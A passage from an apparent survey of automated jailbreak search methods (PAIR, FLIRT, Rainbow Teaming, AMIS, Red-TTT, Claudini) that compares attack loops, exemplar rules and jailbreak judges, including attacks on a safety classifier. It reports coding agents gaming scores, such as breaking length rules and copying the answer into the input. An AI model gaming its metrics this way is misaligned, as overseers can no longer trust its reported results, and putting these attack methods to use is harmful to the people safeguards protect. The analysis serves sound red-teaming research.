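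The success rate in this score is measured on requests that can vary, because the loop has no fixed list. The attack code gets eight categories of harm and has a model write the prompts, and the agent can change how often each category comes up. It can therefore raise its success rate by attempting easy categories more often. The coverage terms limit this only a little, because a category counts in full after three successes. In the run with full control, the agent installed weighted sampling of categories. That may have been good tactics, but it means the 79% and 46% success rates were measured on different sets of requests.

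*Claudini* (2026) works on the gradient-based attacks that Zou and colleagues introduced. A coding agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the code and results of more than 30 published attack algorithms, writes a new one, runs it and tries again. No judge takes part. Each algorithm searches for a string $x$ that makes the target likely to produce a chosen text $t_1, \dots, t_T$, and its score is the loss

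$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\,(t_i \mid \text{prompt containing } x,\; t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Lower is better. One of the targets was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that decides whether a message breaks a safety policy. For this model, the chosen text was a verdict that the message is fine. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm succeeded on 48% of these, and the best algorithms from two separate runs of the agent succeeded on 75% and 80%.

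All three projects depended on what people had already published. When Yuan and colleagues removed the better of the two starting systems from the archive, the search stopped improving after the second generation. In *Claudini*, Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on one task with the full library, but 2.12 when it started with one algorithm and an internet connection. The researchers found that their agents mostly recombined known methods and tuned their settings. Yuan and colleagues call their system's strategies emergent but also trace them to existing papers, and the same few techniques appeared in almost every generation.

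Gautam and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that an outer loop can invent techniques. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the starting techniques worked on only 1% to 2% of attempts, and two techniques that the agent added later produced 97% of all successes. But the agent's instructions included a list of techniques and hints for attacking such models, so it is unclear how much it invented. A developer should probably expect these loops to find whatever known ideas still work on a new model, which is useful, rather than to discover unknown kinds of weakness.

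Such a search costs little. Gautam and colleagues spent \$116 on two complete runs, more than half of it on the judges, and testing a further model costs \$1 to \$3. Running a finished attack system can still be expensive, because it may make many calls for each request. *Learning to Coordinate* goes back to adapting the procedure for each request, on the grounds that a design that suits one request wastes effort on another. Its trained controller decides after each attempt whether to change the procedure. The paper reports success rates 1.4 to 4.5 points higher than EvoSynth's, with about 36% fewer tokens per request, not counting training the controller.

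### What each search kept for testing

| Work | What the loop rewrites | What it searched on | Separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | template | 100 requests | none for the 60% result; 100 new requests in another experiment |
| *Distract* | template | 50 requests | 470 and 100 new requests |
| Freenor and colleagues | attacker's instructions | 384 attacks that the attacker made up | none reported |
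| Shamsi and colleagues | target's system prompt | 150 requests | not stated |
| Yuan and colleagues | attack program | training part of HarmBench | validation part of HarmBench, two other request sets, a second judge, human raters |
| Gautam and colleagues | attack program | prompts that the program generates | five new target models, same judges |
| *Claudini* | attack algorithm | one request, or five random texts | 40 new requests, or a different task on a new model |

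A separate test set protects against overfitting only if nobody uses it to choose which version to report. For the safeguard model, *Claudini* reports whichever of about 100 versions per run had the highest success rate on the 40 test requests. That choice will explain some of the lead over published algorithms, but the lead is too large, at 80% against 48%, for it to explain everything. The loss on the test requests, a finer measure, is also lower for the agent's algorithm, at 0.23 against 0.91.

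Gautam and colleagues' test on new models needs a similar correction. They collected the successful prompts from one run into a set of 200, which succeeded 40% of the time on five models that the search had never attacked, compared with 23% for the best existing collection. But one of the five, GPT-4.1 mini, is a smaller version of a model that the search had attacked, and the set succeeded on it 88% of the time. Without GPT-4.1 mini, the averages are 28% and 19.5%, which cuts the lead from 17 points to 8.5.

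Their second collection of prompts, from the run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, shows what happens without repeated trials. Every prompt in it had succeeded once, but when the researchers sent the prompts again, only about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. They attribute this to randomness in the targets' replies. Keeping whatever succeeds on one try also favours lucky prompts, so the success rate was bound to fall when the prompts were sent again.

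### Agents that game the score

An optimiser that can write code has more ways to raise a score than one that can only reword a template. In one of *Claudini*'s runs against the safeguard model, Claude had stopped finding real improvements by about version 95. It then made the attack string longer than the rules allowed, tried many random seeds, and started each search from the best string of the previous one. The training loss fell sharply, but testing on held-out requests showed that the new versions did no better there.

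The main text of *AUTORISE* describes no gaming of this kind. Its agent cannot edit the code that computes the score, which rules out the crudest methods.

Yuan and colleagues also checked whether their systems had learned to exploit the judge. They had five people rate 200 replies and compared the majority view with the judge's verdict. The judge's precision was 91%, and they conclude that the successes are real. Most probably are, but the published rates imply that the judge accepted about 13 of the 52 replies that the majority considered harmless. A second judge, StrongREJECT, which grades how useful a reply would be for the harmful purpose, gave the attacks on Llama 2 an average of 0.58 out of 1, while the in-loop judge counted 96% of them as successes. The scales differ, so these figures are compatible, but many of the accepted replies must have been of limited use.

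GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that testing on held-out examples did not reveal, because the shortcut worked on those examples too. *Claudini*'s second task was to force a model to output random sequences of ten tokens, using an input of fifteen. The input had room for the whole sequence, and within eight attempts GPT-5.5 used this to write an algorithm that started by copying the answer into it. The algorithm had the lowest training loss of any agent's, 0.09, and a loss of 0.04 on new random sequences, against 0.26 for the best algorithm from Opus 4.6. By the usual standard, it had generalised. The researchers then tried the algorithms on a different task, prompt injection against a model that its developers had trained to resist such attacks. There the shortcut did worse than a published algorithm with well-tuned settings, while the algorithm from Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on the larger version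 of that model.

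## What do examples in the attacker's context contribute?

Most of the searches described so far show the attacker or optimiser earlier attempts. PAIR gives its attacker the attacker's own history, OPRO gives its optimiser a list of scored instructions, and Freenor and colleagues give their optimiser pairs of similar attacks with different success rates. An exemplar is an earlier prompt, usually with its score, that the program puts in a model's context for the model to learn from.

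Exemplars work because a language model's output depends on everything in its context. If $I$ stands for the attacker's instructions and $E$ for the exemplars, the attacker draws each new prompt $P$ from a probability distribution:

$$P \sim A(\,\cdot \mid I, E).$$

Replacing the examples in the attacker's context changes which prompts it is likely to write, even though its weights and instructions stay the same. If all the examples open with a piece of fiction, the next prompt will probably open with one too. The change takes effect on the next call and needs no training, so it works even when the tester has no access to the attacker's weights.

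The search becomes a feedback cycle when the attacker's own successful prompts are used as its examples. The attacker writes a prompt and the target replies. If the judge accepts the reply, the program adds the prompt to the set of examples $E$ before asking the attacker for another. The context has limited room, so the program also needs a rule for which examples to keep.

### Sampling by score

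Perez and colleagues used examples without a feedback cycle. They already had half a million questions that their model had written without examples, and a classifier's estimate $r$ of the probability that the reply to each question was offensive. For every new question, they put five of the old ones in the model's context, sampling each with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, with $T = 0.1$. A question with $r = 0.9$ was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with $r = 0.1$, so most examples probably came from the small share of questions that had received offensive replies.

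The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the old ones and were about as diverse. Fine-tuning the model on the same successful questions gave a similar rate of offensive replies but less diversity. The size of the pool probably helped keep the new questions diverse, since it held thousands of successful questions and the program drew a new handful each time. New questions never entered the pool, so no single success could come to dominate it.

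### Queues that keep the attacker's successes

Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, closed the loop. Their method, which *FERRET* (2026) still uses as a baseline, starts from a few handwritten prompts and runs for 1,000 iterations. A new prompt can become an exemplar only if safety classifiers mark the target's output as unsafe. Mehrabi and colleagues compared four rules for what it replaces:

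- First in, first out: the new prompt replaces the oldest exemplar, so the handwritten ones soon disappear.
- Last in, first out: the new prompt replaces the most recent addition, and the other exemplars never change.
- Scoring: the new prompt replaces the lowest-scoring exemplar if its own score is higher.
- Scoring with last in, first out: only the most recent addition can change, and normally only for a higher score.

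Most of their targets were versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but one experiment targeted GPT-Neo, a small language model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of prompts that were not repeats. "Sampling" is Perez and colleagues' method.

| Rule | Success, images | Distinct prompts, images | Success, text | Distinct prompts, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
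| First in, first out | 54% | 40% | 39% | 94% |
| Last in, first out | 63% | 94% | 46% | 94% |
| Scoring | 85% | 57% | 51% | 85% |
| Scoring with last in, first out | 70% | 97% | 52% | 95% |
| Sampling | 34% | 98% | 10% | 100% |

On images, the scoring rule succeeded most often but repeated prompts far more than the two last-in, first-out rules did. Every repeat of a working prompt counts as another success. In one run with a different attacker, BLOOM, the scoring rule succeeded on 87% of attempts, but only 3.9% of the prompts were distinct, or about 39 in 1,000 attempts. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of how many weaknesses the target has.

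To make the prompts more varied, Mehrabi and colleagues added a second term to the score, the average dissimilarity between exemplars. Giving this term more weight produced more distinct prompts and fewer successes.

The comparison with Perez and colleagues' method is less fair than it looks because Mehrabi and colleagues gave that method a pool of only 1,000 questions, compared with half a million in the original. They acknowledge that the method can't find good exemplars if the pool contains few successes. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) later tried the four queue rules on other language models. The scoring rule again produced the least varied wording, but it succeeded only about as often as the first-in, first-out rule, so its large lead on image generators may not carry over to text.

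### How one wrong verdict spreads

A toy run shows what can happen when a program always keeps the four highest-scoring exemplars. Letters stand for framings, so C1 is a variation on C. Framings A and B get harmful replies from the target, and C and D do not. In the first generation, C1 gets a long, on-topic reply with nothing usable in it, but the judge wrongly gives it a 9.

| Generation | Exemplars kept, with scores | Average score | Framings left | Exemplars with harmful replies |
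|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A 6, B 5, C 4, D 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | C1 9, A1 7, A 6, B 5 | 6.75 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | C1 9, C2 9, C3 9, A1 7 | 8.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | C1 9, C2 9, C3 9, C4 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The average score doubles while the number of harmful replies falls from two to none. Part of the problem is that copies of one framing push out all the others, which would have happened even if C1 had been a real success. The judge's error makes this much worse, because C1's descendants get the same kind of reply and the judge makes the same mistake each time.

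Removing the newest exemplar first would have limited the damage to one exemplar. Keeping at most one exemplar per framing would also have kept A and B.

Mehrabi and colleagues randomly flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the classifiers' verdicts to test whether the judge's errors would upset their results. The scoring rule still had success rates of 89%, 88% and 78%. But random errors are easier to withstand than consistent ones. If the judge in the toy run had a 5% chance of wrongly accepting any harmless reply, the chance of its accepting C2, C3 and C4 as well would be 1 in 8,000, whereas a judge with a consistent blind spot would accept all three.

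### One slot for each kind of attack

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, with room for one prompt in each of the 100 cells. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random, and a different cell to fill. It favours cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. The attacker rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category, then its attack style.
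3. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original prompt. Otherwise the target replies to it.
4. The judge compares the reply with the one that the cell's current prompt received, and the prompt with the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

A successful prompt can therefore have descendants across the grid, but each descendant must win a comparison to take a cell. After 2,000 iterations against Llama 2 7B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024), GPT-4, a held-out judge that took no part in the search, rated about 92% of the prompts in the grid as successful.

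A separate cell for each kind of attack was not enough to keep the prompts different. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check in step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. Their self-BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words they share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had found text that worked in many cells and reused it with small changes.

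Earlier prompts can also increase variety. In a separate experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues searched for trivia questions that a model would get wrong. Using existing questions as starting points filled 97% of the grid with a self-BLEU of 0.50, compared with 90% and 0.60 when each question was written from scratch. An attacker without examples tends to repeat the same patterns, and asking it to adapt an old question to a new cell can disrupt them.

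The grid limits how far the judge's wrong verdicts spread but doesn't remove them. In a search for prompts that get help with cyberattacks, the automatic judge accepted the prompts in all 100 cells for each of four targets, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%. A falsely accepted prompt can keep real attacks out of its cell, and the program can still pick it as a starting point for other cells. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts per cell, so a real attack can stay in the grid without displacing a false one.

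Developers want varied prompts partly because they train models on them. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 of the prompts they found. The success rate of 300 other prompts from the same method fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the fine-tuned model still reached a 39% success rate, so training on even this fairly varied collection left some weaknesses.

### Strategy libraries and crowdsourced tactics

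AutoDAN-Turbo, from 2024, stores descriptions of tactics instead of whole prompts. After a successful attempt, it adds the tactic to a library, then retrieves tactics from the library for later attempts. A tactic learned on one request can therefore help with another, unlike in PAIR, which keeps a separate history for each request.

Two teams compared AutoDAN-Turbo with PAIR on GPT-4o and got opposite rankings. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, found that AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 49% of requests and PAIR on 35%. Koo and colleagues found 38% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 84% for PAIR. The teams used different requests and judges, so it is hard to say how much AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy library helps.

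A larger library doesn't guarantee more variety either. To imitate AutoDAN-Turbo, Gautam and colleagues limited their agent to adding techniques as text. The agent added seven techniques, but each made the prompts more novel for only one or two cycles, and diversity levelled off at about 0.40 however large the library grew.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues at Capital One, 2026) takes its examples from people. It uses about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics that an earlier project, WildTeaming, collected from the internet. WildTeaming combines requests and tactics at random and has an attacker model turn each combination into a prompt. Zymet, Luo and colleagues kept the attacker but trained a neural network with only about 2,200 weights to choose the combinations.

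In each trial, the network estimates the expected success $\mu$ of 500 random combinations and its uncertainty $\sigma$ about each. For each combination, the program draws a score from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. It sends the combination with the highest score to the attacker, then uses the judge's verdict to update the network. An unfamiliar combination has a large $\sigma$, so it is sometimes chosen even when its $\mu$ is low. One setting controls the size of these uncertainties, and Zymet and colleagues tried a cautious version that explores widely and an aggressive one that sticks to what has worked.

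The table shows results from 10,000 trials of each method against Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024. Similarity is averaged over pairs of successful prompts, and a value of 1 means that the prompts' embeddings point in the same direction.

| How the program chose | Successes | Different requests among them | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 876 | 864 | 0.26 |
| Cautious network | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.27 |
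| Aggressive network | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.35 |

The aggressive network had five times as many successes as random choice but broke only 22% more requests. The cautious network had far fewer successes than the aggressive one but broke more requests, and its prompts were almost as varied as those from random choice. The cautious network was more useful for a developer who wants to know which requests get through.

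These gains don't show how much the tactics contributed, because the network also selected the requests and could raise its success rate by picking ones the target was more likely to answer. Zymet and colleagues' analysis suggests that the choice of requests mattered a lot, since the aggressive network narrowed its range of requests but hardly narrowed its range of tactics.

Another test used fixed requests from HarmBench, so the network could choose only the tactic. It succeeded on 93% of requests to Llama 3 70B, compared with the 67% that AutoDAN-Turbo's developers had reported. The test didn't include a comparison with randomly chosen tactics, so it doesn't show how much the learned choice added. Each request also got up to 150 attempts, which gave the judge many chances to mistake a harmless reply for a successful jailbreak.

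### What happens when the examples are taken away

Koo and colleagues' system, AMIS, avoids this confusion between requests and examples because it uses the same 50 requests throughout. For each request, the attacker receives the five best prompts so far and writes five more, and the program keeps the best five of the ten. After five steps, the system revises the judge's rubric and begins another round. Half of the starting prompts in the new round are the best from the previous round, and the other half use openings from a fixed list.

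In one experiment, Koo and colleagues made every round start from the fixed list alone. The success rate on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, fell from 88% to 80% of requests, and the StrongREJECT score for the replies fell from 0.42 to 0.28 out of 1.

The first drop is only four requests out of 50 and could easily be chance. The second is more convincing, and another result helps explain it. When Koo and colleagues kept the original rubric and ran 25 steps without restarting, the StrongREJECT score was also 0.28. Revising the rubric therefore seems to have improved the replies only when earlier prompts carried over. That would make sense if a new rubric helps only when the attacker already has good prompts, and five steps are too few to find them again. But these results come from one target and apparently one run of each version.

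### How much variety do these loops lose?

In the experiments above, loops that selected harder for success generally produced more similar prompts, but the loss of diversity varied enormously. With Falcon as the attacker, Mehrabi and colleagues' scoring rule succeeded on 82% of attempts against the ordinary Stable Diffusion model, and 98% of its prompts were distinct. With BLOOM as the attacker and a slightly safer target, the same rule produced only 3.9% distinct prompts, as reported above. A tester therefore needs to look at the prompts to know whether a loop has collapsed.

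The evidence is thin. Mehrabi and colleagues' most extreme results come from image generators and from attackers with only a few billion parameters, which were more likely to get stuck repeating text than current models are. The measures of prompt diversity also differ, and each has a weakness. Counting distinct prompts treats two prompts as different if a single word has changed, self-BLEU misses paraphrases, and similarity of meaning can be high just because all the prompts concern the same request.

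More importantly, all three describe the attacker's text, not the target's weaknesses. A better test would fix the weakness behind one group of prompts and see how many of the other prompts also stop working. Samvelyan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment comes close, but they trained on prompts from the whole grid at once, so the experiment can't separate one weakness from another.

### Putting experience into the weights

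Training the attacker is the main alternative to showing it examples, and it has the same tendency to collapse. Perez and colleagues' trained model ended up mostly repeating one tactic. Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding variety directly. For each request, their attacker writes a group of prompts. A prompt the judge accepts gets 1 point, plus up to 1 more for differing from the others in its group, and a prompt that fails gets nothing.

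Before this training, they fine-tuned the attacker on 2,000 varied examples based on jailbreaks from the internet. The finished attacker succeeded on 65% of HarmBench requests, averaged over eight models from 2025 or earlier, and its diversity scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.99. A version trained without the 2,000 examples succeeded on 56%, with diversity scores between 0.84 and 0.88. Good examples therefore seem to matter for a trained attacker too. The high diversity scores are weaker evidence of variety than they appear, because they measure much the same thing the attacker was rewarded for.

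Guo and colleagues' attacker stops learning once training ends. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, instead update the attacker during the attack on each request. The attacker writes a small group of prompts, the judge scores the replies, and one training step adjusts a small set of added weights before the next group. The size and direction of the adjustment for prompt $i$, in a set of $n$ prompts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, depend on

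$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}} - \frac{1}{n}.$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the prompt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With $\beta = 2$ and rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2, the values of $A_i$ are about –0.23, –0.23, –0.13 and +0.60. Only the best prompt becomes more likely, although the third prompt's reward was also above average. This suits a search that needs only one success per request.

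Hu and colleagues gave every method 120 attempts per request. Drawing 120 prompts from an unchanging attacker succeeded on 55.9% of requests on average, and Red-TTT succeeded on 72.4%. Red-TTT did better in all 12 combinations of attack method and target, including those against the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

PAIR and TAP, which learn only through the context, did much worse than plain repeated sampling. Against Llama 3 8B, with the simplest attacker, PAIR succeeded on 15% of requests and TAP on 7%, while repeated sampling succeeded on 49%. This is weaker evidence than it appears that earlier attempts in the context do more harm than good. A single attempt by the same attacker succeeded on 7.5% of requests, so TAP gained nothing from up to 120 attempts, which suggests a problem with how it selected prompts or decided to stop in this set-up. The attacker, with only 7 billion parameters,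 may also have made poor use of its history.

Red-TTT still relies on earlier prompts, which it uses as training examples. Each training step includes the two best from previous groups. Without them, the success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 66% to 46%, slightly below repeated sampling. With four instead of two, it was 56%. Most other changes to the method also removed nearly all of its advantage, so it may need careful tuning for each new target.

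The judge's errors matter here too, because the training reward includes the same HarmBench classifier that helps count the successes. Hu and colleagues rescored the replies to the simplest attacker with a separate Gemini judge, and Red-TTT kept its lead. A mistake in the weights is harder to remove than a bad exemplar. A tester who discovers that C1 was a false success can delete it and its descendants from the context, but has to go back to earlier weights to undo a training step. Red-TTT does this before every request, so nothing it learns on one request helps with the next.

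## Should the judge give a verdict or a grade?

A judge can give a yes-or-no verdict or grade each reply on a scale, and PAIR has used both methods. Its first version relied on GPT-4's grades, while the July 2024 version used Llama Guard, which labels each reply "safe" or "unsafe".

A success rate requires a verdict on each reply, but a grade can be turned into a verdict by setting a threshold. A search also has to choose between failed prompts, and it can't do that from verdicts alone because they mark every failure the same. Verdicts and grades both depend on what the judge counts as success, and judges differ a lot on that.

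### What different judges count as success

The cheapest judge looks for refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical one, which counts a reply as a success if it is at least ten characters long, doesn't begin with an error or block message from the provider, and contains none of 30 phrases. The rule is free and instant, which helps when there are about 215,000 replies to label. But it accepts any reply that isn't a refusal, even one on a different subject. It can also reject harmful replies. The list that Zou and colleagues introduced includes "illegal", "OpenAI" and "creativity", so a harmful reply that uses one of those words counts as a refusal.

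A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Llama Guard checks replies against categories such as violence and criminal planning. HarmBench's classifier takes a description of the requested behaviour and classifies whether the reply is an instance of it. The difference matters because a reply can contain toxic language without answering the request, and a harmful answer can use neutral language, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out.

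The third kind of judge is an ordinary language model with a rubric in its prompt. A tester can change the rubric in minutes, and its exact wording affects which replies count as successful jailbreaks. Koo and colleagues' yes-or-no prompt counts harmful content as a success even if the target presents it as fiction or adds a disclaimer. JailbreakRadar, one of the judges Mu compared, can count a relevant reply that only expresses willingness to give the information, as long as the reply adds something beyond the prompt.

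### How often judges agree with people

Chao and colleagues compared all three kinds on 100 prompt-reply pairs. The last column below is calculated from their error rates.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies accepted | Harmful replies missed | Precision if 1 reply in 10 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, graded | 88% | 16% | 7% | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, graded | 74% | 7% | 51% | 44% |
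| Refusal keywords | 80% | 23% | 16% | 29% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% | 42% |
| Llama-13B classifier | 81% | 11% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% | 46% |

Chao and colleagues write that they chose Llama Guard because it had the lowest false acceptance rate, but the BERT classifier's rate was lower. Llama Guard also misses nearly half of the real jailbreaks, and if one reply in ten is harmful, its precision is only 7 points higher than GPT-4's.

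GPT-4 Turbo missed 51% of jailbreaks and the older GPT-4 model missed 7%, though both used the same rubric. Only a score of 10 counted as a jailbreak, so a model that seldom gives a 10 will look like a poor judge even if it ranks the replies well. A lower threshold might have made GPT-4 Turbo the better judge of the two.

Later comparisons show how much these figures depend on the sample. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), the same version of GPT-4, with a very similar rubric, agreed with experts on 92 of 100 pairs. It accepted 4.8% of the harmless replies, compared with 16% in the earlier sample. That is three mistakes against about eight, so some of the difference may be chance. The keyword rule agreed with the experts on only 62 pairs. Its error rates imply that it accepted 66 replies, 33 of them harmful.

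*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a test on 200 pairs for JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The keyword rule's agreement was 56%, compared with 72% for Llama Guard, 78% for HarmBench's classifier and 88% for the newer Llama Guard 2. Keyword rules probably do well on samples where most harmless replies are plain refusals, but they do badly when the target answers without giving anything harmful. A search that rewards any reply that isn't a refusal will produce many such answers.

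### Replies that comply but are useless

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4, but found that the full replies were mostly empty or incoherent. They argue that many reported success rates have the same problem, because judges often check only whether the target refused.

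Their own judge, StrongREJECT, has a model decide whether the target refused and then grade the reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. With both grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a cheerful reply with no content. A grade of 4 for specificity and 5 for how convincing the reply is give (0.75 + 1) / 2, or 0.875. Because the formula averages the two grades, a reply that is very convincing but completely unspecific can score 0.5.

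To compare judges, Souly and colleagues paid five people to grade 1,361 replies from four models to prompts from 17 jailbreak methods. The table shows six of the nine judges. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and a positive average error means the judge rated replies as more harmful than people did. The last column compares the judge's ranking of the jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the people's ranking, where 1 means the same order and –1 means the reverse.

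| Judge | Output | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | verdict | +0.48 | –0.39 |
| Model asked whether the target refused | verdict | +0.35 | –0.29 |
| PAIR's rubric | grade | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | verdict | –0.16 | –0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | verdict | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | grade | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The judge's accuracy depended more on its criteria than on whether it gave a verdict or a grade, and grades were not more accurate in general. HarmBench's classifier, which answers yes or no, had almost no average error, while PAIR's ten-point rubric overrated replies.

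Methods that the keyword rule ranked higher tended to get somewhat lower grades from people. Souly and colleagues argue that methods that prevent refusals also tend to make the target's answers worse, so a judge that checks only for refusals overrates them. They tested 37 methods on Dolphin, a model without safety training, so that lower scores would reflect worse answers rather than refusals. They also applied the methods to 171 ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the methods best at preventing refusals tended to damage the answers most. Methods that disguise the request in an unusual encoding seem most likely to do this. PAIR, which rewords requests in plain language, was among the few methods that got useful answers.

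In September 2026, Mu compared StrongREJECT with five other judges, running all of them except HarmBench's classifier on the same underlying model. JADES did best. It splits a request into weighted sub-questions, grades the answer to each and combines the grades. It matched human judgement on 92% of 400 labelled pairs and counted 6% of the failed attempts as successes. StrongREJECT matched human judgement on 90% of the pairs and HarmBench's classifier on 88%.

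A second set had 330 replies, none of them refusals. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of them, but only 65% of the replies it labeled as jailbreaks were real ones. Labeling every reply as not a jailbreak would have produced 78% agreement, because only 73 were real jailbreaks.

Mu concludes that adding structure to the judgement helps. JADES and StrongREJECT both grade parts of the reply and then apply a threshold, so a tester who only wants a verdict may still do better by grading first. HarmBench's classifier doesn't fit this explanation, since it gives one verdict and did almost as well as StrongREJECT. JADES's developers also created the first set of pairs, which could have favoured their judge, but JADES led on the second set too.

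### Why a grade is easier to climb

Suppose 1% of an attacker's prompts succeed. A yes-or-no judge gives the same answer to about 99 prompts in 100, and its verdicts don't show which failure to build on. Each verdict carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit if yes and no were equally likely. A grade from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits. If a change to the prompt raises the grade from 2 to 4, the search can keep that change even though no prompt has succeeded yet.

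The choice between a verdict and a grade matters most in the inner loop. A template search averages its verdicts over many requests, and the average of 50 verdicts is a grade with 51 possible values. Yu and colleagues' template search made progress using only verdicts. Averaging helps less when successes are very rare, because at a 1% success rate, 50 requests produce no successes about 60% of the time.

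A grade also has to track how close the target is to a harmful reply. A judge might give general safety advice a 4 and a longer version of it a 5, even though the target is no closer to a harmful reply. And if grades jump straight from 1 to 10, as in the TAP runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, they give the attacker little more information than a verdict would.

Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, compared verdicts with grades. They trained a small neural network to choose how to rewrite a template, for example by shortening it or merging it with another. The reward was based on the similarity between the target's reply and a reference answer, with no judge model. One version used the similarity itself as a grade, and the other gave a verdict of 1 if the similarity was above 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The table shows average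 success rates over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Target | Yes-or-no reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32% (27–38) | 37% (35–38) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% (29–34) | 35% (34–37) |
| Qwen3 4B | 63% (57–69) | 46% (45–48) |
| Tiny-aya | 59% (55–64) | 49% (47–51) |

In their abstract, Mohammedalamen and colleagues credit graded rewards with much of the method's success, but the only clear differences in this table favour the yes-or-no reward. The graded reward did better in every test with safety filters around the target. They suggest that a yes-or-no reward gives too little feedback when a target refuses often. That fits the results with filters, but Qwen doesn't seem to have been an easier target than Llama 3B. Without any template, 16% of requests succeeded on Qwen and 25% on Llama 3B, though both figures are uncertain.

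The success rate used the same 0.7 threshold as the yes-or-no reward, which gave that reward an advantage. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the yes-or-no reward also led to higher average similarity on Qwen and Tiny-aya, and average similarity was what the graded reward measured.

The grade can also be computed from the target's internals. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, labelled 100 attempts by hand. In the successful ones, the target gave less attention (an internal weighting of words) to harmful words in the prompt and more to harmful words in its own written reasoning. They fitted a line separating successes from failures on these two measures and used a prompt's distance from the line as the reward. This gives a continuous score, but only for models whose internals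 the tester can read.

### AMIS: rewriting the rubric during the search

AMIS, a system by Koo and colleagues, guides its search with grades from 1 to 10. After each round, its outer loop compares the grades with yes-or-no labels and has a model write a new rubric.

Let $s_i$ be the grade of reply $i$, and let $s_i^*$ be the ideal grade, which is 10 if the label says the attack succeeded and 1 if it failed. The reply's alignment score is

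$$\alpha_i = 100\left(1 - \frac{|s_i - s_i^*|}{9}\right),$$

and the rubric's score is the average of $\alpha_i$ over all the replies in the log. A failed attack with a grade of 1 scores 100, and a failed attack with a grade of 10 scores 0. A failed attack with a grade of 5.5 is halfway between, so it scores 50. A successful attack with a grade of 8.0 is 2 points below the ideal, out of a possible 9, and scores 77.8.

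GPT-4o-mini writes each new rubric from the earlier ones and their average scores, without information about which replies those rubrics scored wrongly. The first rubric comes from AutoDAN-Turbo. The final one that Koo and colleagues print has shorter descriptions of each score range, such as 1 to 2 for harmless replies and 8 to 10 for detailed guidance.

The table shows AMIS's results on the 50 AdvBench requests, for models from 2024 and 2025. A request counts as broken after one accepted reply, as in Koo and colleagues' re-runs of PAIR and TAP. "Best rival" is the highest rate among the earlier methods they re-ran, and the StrongREJECT column averages the best score for each request.

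| Target | Best rival | AMIS | AMIS, HarmBench's question | AMIS, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 100% | 98% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 98% | 98% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 100% | 98% | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46% | 88% | 72% | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38% | 100% | 94% | 0.70 |

The HarmBench column shows Koo and colleagues' rescoring with a prompt that AMIS's search had not used. AMIS's rate fell by 16 points on Haiku and 6 on Sonnet 4, but no rival exceeded 42% on either. On a second set of 100 requests, AMIS's rates on these two models didn't change.

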